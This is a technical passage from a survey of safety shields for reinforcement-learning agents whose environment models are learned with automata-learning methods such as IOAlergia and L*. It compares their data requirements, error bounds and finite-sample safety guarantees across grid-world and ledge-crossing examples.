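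Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, improved on RegORL. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they state that their state-merging learner recovers the correct automaton with high probability from about

$$\frac{1}{d_{\min}\,\mu_0}$$

episodes. Here μ₀ is the distinguishability under their measure, and d_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and observation at any time step. If a shield blocks an action, d_min is zero and the bound is infinite. The dependence on μ₀ also looks too optimistic. Their test has the same square-root form as IOAlergia's, so it seems to need a number of episodes that grows with 1/μ₀².

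Their main improvement is in how they measure the difference between two states. They illustrate it with the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. The agent learns from its observation at the start whether the goal is above or below the junction. Everything in the corridor looks the same, so two states in the middle differ only in what happens if the agent reaches either end. RegORL compares the probabilities of individual sequences. For two states six moves from the start, the largest difference is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and it shrinks exponentially as the corridor gets longer.

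Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of patterns, such as whether a certain observation appears anywhere in the rest of the episode. This combines all the routes to the end of the corridor, so in long episodes the difference approaches 1. For a shield, "the rest of the episode contains an accident" would be an obvious pattern to include. But the user has to choose suitable patterns, because the learner can't separate two states if every pattern is equally likely from both.

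In experiments, the pattern-based learner worked well on small problems. On a T-maze with a horizon of five steps, it found an automaton with 18 states, and the resulting policy earned an average reward of 4. FlexFringe, an established automata learning program, found an automaton with 29 states, and its policy earned 0. On a navigation task called Mini-hall, the pattern-based learner earned 0.91, compared with 0.33 for FlexFringe, but its automaton had 5,134 states to FlexFringe's 897.

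The automata are this large partly because the method never merges states from different time steps. Being on a ledge at step 3 and on the same ledge at step 7 count as two states, and each needs its own data. In the slippery grid worlds, where episodes last 200 steps, a single tile could become up to 200 states.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) gives newer PAC bounds, but for an easier problem, in which only the rewards depend on the history. L* with sampling has a limit theorem but no comparable bound. Tappler and colleagues leave a PAC analysis to future work and expect that choosing a suitable distance between models will be challenging.

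### L* and IOAlergia with the same amount of data

In the same study, Tappler and colleagues measured the accuracy of models learned from a finite amount of data. They gave L* and IOAlergia about the same number of observations from four simulated systems and compared the learned models with the true ones. For the slot machine, they stopped L* at two different points.

Their main measure of error is the discounted bisimilarity distance, which is 0 if two models behave identically and at most 1 otherwise. Differences between the models count for less the more steps it takes to reach them.

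| System | True states | Observations per learner | States (L*) | States (IOAlergia) | Distance (L*) | Distance (IOAlergia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid world | 35 | 3.1 million | 35 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Second grid world | 72 | 3.7 million | 72 | 31 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Coin-flipping protocol | 272 | 0.5 million | 163 | 94 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Slot machine, early stop | 109 | 4.8 million | 109 | 86 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
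| Slot machine, late stop | 109 | 24.3 million | 109 | 97 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The number of states is a poor guide to how much data it takes to learn a system. The protocol has the most states but needed the least data. Tappler and colleagues attribute this to its many different outputs, which make its states easy to tell apart. On the slot machine, the chance of a bar changes only slightly from one spin to the next, so the learner has to detect small differences in probability.

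They also used a model checker to compute the highest probability of various events in each model, which is the same kind of calculation a shield relies on.

| Best chance of | True model | L* | IOAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching the goal within 11 steps (first grid world) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| reaching the goal within 14 steps (second grid world) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| both processes choosing tails (protocol) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
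| the game lasting ten steps (slot machine, late stop) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

IOAlergia did worst in the grid worlds. In its learned model of the second one, the goal is almost unreachable, although a good policy reaches it 93% of the time in the actual grid world. IOAlergia learned from traces of random actions that averaged only about eight steps, so few of them can have reached a goal about a dozen steps away. On the slot machine, five times as much data moved its estimate of the chance of a ten-step game further from the true value, from 0.33 to 0.40.

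The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of L*, because the two learners used different values of α. L* used 0.05 and IOAlergia used 10,000/N, where N is the total length of the traces. In the first grid world, 10,000/N is about 0.003. This lower value makes IOAlergia merge states more readily. By the formula for telling states apart, IOAlergia needs about 1.7 times as many tries to detect the same gap. Tappler and colleagues also report only one model per learner and setting, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

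L* also collected different traces, because it chose its own tests. To check whether this explained its better results, Tappler and colleagues ran IOAlergia on the traces from L*. The resulting models were less accurate overall than those learned from random traces, so better traces alone don't explain L*'s advantage.

IOAlergia is much faster than L*. In the longer slot machine experiment, IOAlergia took about nine minutes and L* took five hours, not counting the time a real system would need to run the tests.

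With much less data, IOAlergia can learn models that rule out traces that can really occur. In an experiment in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)*, it learned a small grid world from 1,000 traces of length 10, and some of the 100 test traces were impossible under the learned model. A shield that used this model would lose track of the agent in such episodes.

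### The budgets of the shield experiments

Waga and colleagues' learner could learn more from its 100,000 to 500,000 steps than it could have in a random environment, because it didn't have to repeat actions to estimate probabilities.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took at most 20,000 samples for each state and action. By the formula for estimating probabilities, that many samples give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true probability, with 95% confidence. ProbGuard used 30 traces per task. Even if the agent visited a state once in every trace, the same formula guarantees an estimate only within 25 percentage points.

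Tappler and colleagues had to learn both states and probabilities for their shields, and their final model could use data from up to six million steps. That is about twice as many steps as L* used for the 35-state grid world, but L* spread its tests over the whole environment, while an agent in training increasingly repeats the same route.

The early shields had far less data. The smallest zigzag world has 20 safe tiles and four actions, so there are 80 tile-action pairs. If the first 1,000 episodes lasted ten steps on average, each pair would get about 125 tries, fewer than the 185 needed for a gap of 0.2 to reach the bound. IOAlergia would also split these tries among the histories that lead to each tile.

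The learned shields still helped in many of these worlds, probably because the most important dangers there are easy to detect. A tile beside a pit produces different observations from one in the open. Even if it didn't, the gap between a move that always ends in a pit and a safe one would be 1, which eight tries of each are enough to detect.

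## What can a shield built from a learned model guarantee?

Nobody seems to have proved a stated level of safety for a shield whose states come from automata learning on a finite set of traces. The existing proofs either make weaker claims or start from known states. From weakest to strongest, the possible claims are:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The shield is exact for the learned model | A correct calculation |
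| The shield is safe if the model covers everything the environment can do | A model that really does cover it, which traces alone can't confirm |
| The shield is safe in the limit | Endless exploration of every allowed action |
| The shield is safe with a stated confidence after a finite amount of data | The right states, and enough samples of every action in every state |

### Exact for the learned model

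Tappler and colleagues write that their shield computes exact probabilities of a violation. These are probabilities in the learned MDP, so if the shield's assessment of an action is wrong, the error comes from the model rather than the calculation.

Exactness alone offers no protection. Tappler and colleagues start with a single-state model, and the shield built from it is exact but allows every action.

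### Safe if the model covers the environment

Let M be the Mealy machine that describes the real environment and M′ the learned one. M′ "abstracts" M if it can process every input sequence that M can process and produces the same outputs for it. M′ may also accept sequences that never occur in reality. Waga and colleagues prove that if M′ abstracts M, an agent with a shield built from M′ never violates the specification in M, whatever the environment does.

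The proof is by contradiction. If the agent obeyed the shield and still had an accident, M processed the inputs that led to it, so M′ can process them too, with the same outputs, and the accident also happens in M′. But the shield comes from solving the safety game on M′, so it allows only actions that keep M′ safe whatever the environment does, and the accident is therefore impossible.

The guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities, so it still holds if the environment makes some moves more or less often. The shield would still work if 2 litres flowed into the tank every second from now on, because the model already includes that inflow, but an inflow of 3 litres would break the guarantee.

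The proof also uses only sequences of allowed actions, so M′ can be wrong about other sequences. For this reason, a shield that blocks "right" everywhere in the cliff world is safe even if its model merges the two rows, but the agent can never walk along the cliff.

The premise is the weak point because no number of traces can confirm it. The next trace could always contain an output that M′ doesn't predict, and one such output is enough to refute the premise. Someone who could inspect the environment's code might be able to check the premise, but an agent with only black-box access can't. While the premise is false, Waga and colleagues' safe sink makes the problem worse, because the shield treats the moves missing from the model as harmless.

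Extra knowledge can turn the theorem into a claim about finite data. Suppose the learner could read the exact water level and knew that each possible combination of inflow and outflow has a probability of at least 1/4. Trying each valve action 34 times at each of the 99 levels between empty and full would then record every possible transition with at least 95% probability. Thirty-four tries are enough because a shield that allows no risk depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so the learner needs to observe each transition only once. In Waga and colleagues' version, however, the outputs are only "low", "safe" and "high", so the learner has to infer the levels.

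The argument that the shield is safe in the limit removes the need to assume the premise. But it doesn't bound how long the shield takes to become safe, so any number of accidents could happen first.

### How errors in the probabilities affect the shield

For an MDP shield, a claim about finite data has to say how much an inaccurate model can distort the safety values. Suppose the learner has found the right states and every estimated distribution P̂ is within ε of the true one in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

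$$\frac12\sum_{s'}\left|P(s,a,s')-\hat P(s,a,s')\right|\le\varepsilon$$

If an action has only two outcomes, such as falling and not falling, this is simply the error in the estimated risk.

The error in a safety value grows by at most ε with each step, so after h steps it is at most hε. An action's value for h steps is an average of values for h − 1 steps, all between 0 and 1. Using P̂ instead of P shifts that average by at most ε, and errors in the averaged values shift it by at most the error for h − 1 steps. Choosing the best action doesn't increase this bound, because if every action's value is off by at most some amount, so is the largest value.

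The shield allows action a if its estimated value is at least λ times the best estimated value. Applying the error bound to both sides gives

$$val(s,a,h)\;\ge\;\lambda\,\max_b val(s,b,h)\;-\;(1+\lambda)\,h\,\varepsilon$$

where all the values are now the true ones. With Tappler and colleagues' settings, λ = 0.95 and h = 2, and with ε = 0.01, the last term is 0.039. If the best action keeps the agent safe with probability 0.98, an allowed action does so with probability at least 0.892, compared with 0.931 for a perfect model.

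By the same reasoning, the shield is certain to allow any action whose true value exceeds the threshold by at least 0.039. If an action's true value lies between this limit and the earlier one, whether the shield allows it depends on which data happened to be sampled.

The model has to be more accurate when an action's value is closer to the threshold. On the icy ledge, "fast" has a value of 0.75, and the threshold is 0.931. With a horizon of one step, errors of up to 0.09 can't change the shield's decision, and a little over 200 tries of each action would usually keep the errors that small. On tile A, "fast" has a value of 0.95, so the errors have to stay below 0.01, which takes about 19,400 tries. A shield can therefore become reliable about serious dangers with much less data than it needs for borderline ones.

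A longer horizon needs a much better model. With 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the last term is 1.95, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. Bringing the term back down to 0.039 would require ε = 0.0002 and about 2,500 times as many tries. The bound covers the worst case, in which the errors at every step push in the same direction. Real shields will usually do better, though the bound doesn't guarantee this.

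### One wrong merge

The bound assumes that the learned states are correct, so a single wrong merge can invalidate it. When IOAlergia merged the two ledges into one state, that state had 60 falls in 1,000 fast crossings. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 10.3% for the risk of falling, but the true risk on the icy ledge is 25%.

The interval is far off because it is calculated as if all 1,000 crossings came from the same place. The real error for the icy ledge is 0.19, while the learner would calculate about 0.04. With a fixed risk limit of 15%, even a shield designed for the worst case in the interval would allow "fast" on the ice. If the tiles stayed merged and most new data came from tile A, the interval would get narrower around the wrong number.

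A complete guarantee would therefore also have to limit the chance of a wrong merge, and IOAlergia's α doesn't limit it. Doing so requires knowing the minimum difference between any two states and having enough data on each history. Ronca and De Giacomo's work on regular decision processes makes such assumptions, but its guarantee concerns the agent's reward, not the safety of a shield.

### What passing a set of tests shows

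Another approach is to test the finished model against the environment. A test doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at the model's states, so it can expose a wrong merge. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) explains what random tests can show when they replace an equivalence query.

Suppose a hypothesis for a deterministic machine is wrong on more than a share ε of the sequences that the tester might draw. The chance that it passes q independent tests is then at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). Angluin sets the number of tests so that the chance of wrongly accepting the i-th hypothesis is at most δ/2^i. These chances add up to at most δ, however many hypotheses the learner goes through. Setting ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 gives the 369 tests for a first hypothesis.

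*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) contrasts this with the exact identification possible with a true equivalence query. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses the same number of tests to check learned models of programs. In both papers, the error is a probability under the distribution the tests came from.

A shielded agent produces a different distribution. Suppose each test consists of ten random actions, with four to choose from at each step. Any particular sequence then comes up about once in a million tests, but a trained agent may follow one such sequence in almost every episode. If the model is wrong only about that sequence, it will almost certainly pass all 369 tests, and the agent will run into the error in almost every episode.

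More generally, if the agent is at most C times as likely as the tester to produce any given sequence, the model is wrong on at most a fraction Cε of the agent's sequences. Here C can be about a million, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

The tester could use the agent's own episodes instead, but that fixes the mismatch only until the agent learns something new or the program updates the shield. If both stay fixed, counting accidents is simpler and needs no model. After 299 independent episodes without an accident, the accident rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A model is wanted for making claims about untested policies, and random tests don't support those claims.

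When outcomes depend on chance, 369 tests aren't enough even for this guarantee. One fall on the icy ledge doesn't contradict a model that gives falling a probability of 6%, so the tester has to compare frequencies.

### What a perfect model leaves open

Even with the true model, a shield that checks each step separately doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. One of Heck and colleagues' examples amounts to a walk in three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of disaster or a detour with no risk. The last stage has a 10% risk of disaster whatever the agent does. If the limit for the whole walk is 20%, the agent can take one shortcut, for a total risk of 19%, but taking both exceeds the limit, at 27.1%.

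At both shortcuts, the shield of Jansen and colleagues assumes that the agent will act safely afterwards, so it compares δ times 0.19, the risk of taking the shortcut, with 0.10, the smallest risk available. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts, so the agent can exceed the limit. With δ = 0.6, it blocks both, although taking one would have been acceptable. No value of δ gives the right answer, because whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first.

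Heck and colleagues prove that, for any δ and any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the shield fails even a weak version of the safety requirement.

Tappler and colleagues' rule has the same weakness. Suppose an agent has to cross ten ledges in a row, each like tile A. Even if their shield were built from a perfect model, it would allow a fast crossing on every ledge. An agent that always crossed fast would fall in 40% of episodes, compared with 18% for one that always crossed slowly.

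Heck and colleagues define an "optimistic" shield that keeps track of the risk the agent has already taken. In the three-stage walk, the safest policy has a risk of 10%, which leaves room for 10 more percentage points. The first shortcut adds 9 points. The second would add another 8.1, so the shield blocks it.

That still isn't enough in general. In another of their examples, the agent ends up in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that leads to certain disaster, and the risk limit is 50%. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one of the rooms is safe by this standard, whichever room it is, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in, so it must either allow the bad exit in both rooms, which isn't safe, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a safe policy.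 Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield of this kind can guarantee safety while allowing every safe policy.

The two-room example also shows why updating a shield during an episode can be unsafe. Suppose the shield starts by blocking both bad exits and then allows the one in the agent's current room, after checking that the new shield is safe. The check succeeds in either room because the new shield allows only one bad exit. But an agent that always tries to take the bad exit can now do so in both rooms. Heck and colleagues therefore change their shields only between episodes.

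### Guarantees from finite data when the states are known

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove safety for whole episodes after a finite number of samples. Their shield gives the agent a violation budget, which is the amount of risk it may still take. With each action, the agent decides how to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. The shield requires that the expected budget after the step be no larger than the current one, even under the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

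In the three-stage walk, the budget starts at 0.2. The first shortcut fails with probability 0.1, which uses half the budget. If the agent survives, it has 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, left. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent had taken a detour instead of the first shortcut, it would still have 0.2 and could take the second shortcut.

In the example with two rooms, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which room it will end up in. It can reserve the whole budget for either room, but not for both. Because the agent commits to a division in advance, the shield can be safe and still allow every safe policy. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which concerns shields that receive no such commitment.

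For each transition, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval from the exact distribution of the counts. They divide the permitted chance of error among all the transitions. The pit world has ten transitions, so for 95% confidence overall, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.5%. After 300 crossings without a fall, the upper limit on the risk is about 2%. Hoeffding's inequality would give 10%, so the choice of interval makes a large difference when accidents are rare.

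If every true probability lies within its interval, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the risk limit. The guarantee therefore has both a risk limit and a confidence level. For example, a shield might keep the risk of an accident to at most 5% per episode, with 95% confidence. In the remaining 5% of cases, the data were misleading and the guarantee does not bound the risk.

This result requires a good deal of prior knowledge:

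- The safety-relevant states are given. An observation function can simplify them, but the model has only one state per observation, so someone has to distinguish the two ledges in advance.
- Every action in every state needs samples, which in the experiments come from a simulator.
- Either the possible transitions are given, or the smallest probability that any transition can have.

The proof that the shield isn't needlessly strict also assumes that the observations and actions so far determine the exact sequence of states, much like the condition that defines a deterministic labelled MDP. The safety proof doesn't require this assumption.

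Brorholt and colleagues also take the states and possible transitions as given, but their agent collects its data in ordinary episodes, without a simulator that can start in any state. Of their three ways to estimate the probabilities, only the one based on Hoeffding's inequality gives a statistical guarantee from finite data. Their default method loses this guarantee because of how it updates its intervals. In the gravity world, policies trained with the Hoeffding intervals never crashed, but their average reward was −2.56, compared with 8.27 for the default method.

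Even with accurate intervals, the method as a whole wouldn't guarantee safety at a stated confidence, for three reasons. First, the shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken. Second, if no action meets the 5% limit, the shield allows every action within one percentage point of the safest. In the aircraft world, the shield mostly relied on this exception, and 8.3% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe. Third, some exploration steps bypass the shield, and a 100-step training episode has a 99.4% chance of including at least one such step.

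The table compares these two methods with the ones that learn the states.

| Method | States | Possible transitions | Source of data | Guarantee from finite data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | given | given, or their minimum probability is | samples of every state and action | risk of a whole episode |
| Brorholt and colleagues | given | given | training episodes | accuracy of the probabilities, with one of three estimators |
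| Tappler and colleagues | learned | learned | training episodes | none |
| Waga and colleagues | learned | learned | training episodes | none |

### Accidents during learning

None of these methods can protect an agent that starts with no knowledge. Two worlds can look identical at the start, even though "left" leads into a pit and "right" is safe in one, and the reverse is true in the other. Whatever learning algorithm it uses, an agent without data can't tell which world it is in, so whichever action it takes first is fatal in one of them.

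Tappler and colleagues concede that they can't enforce absolute safety and that the agent has to experience some violations to learn what is dangerous. State merging can generalize from a violation to similar situations, but it still needs an initial example. If there is no simulator and no earlier data, and even one accident is unacceptable, someone has to supply a safe starting policy or part of the model before the agent starts acting.
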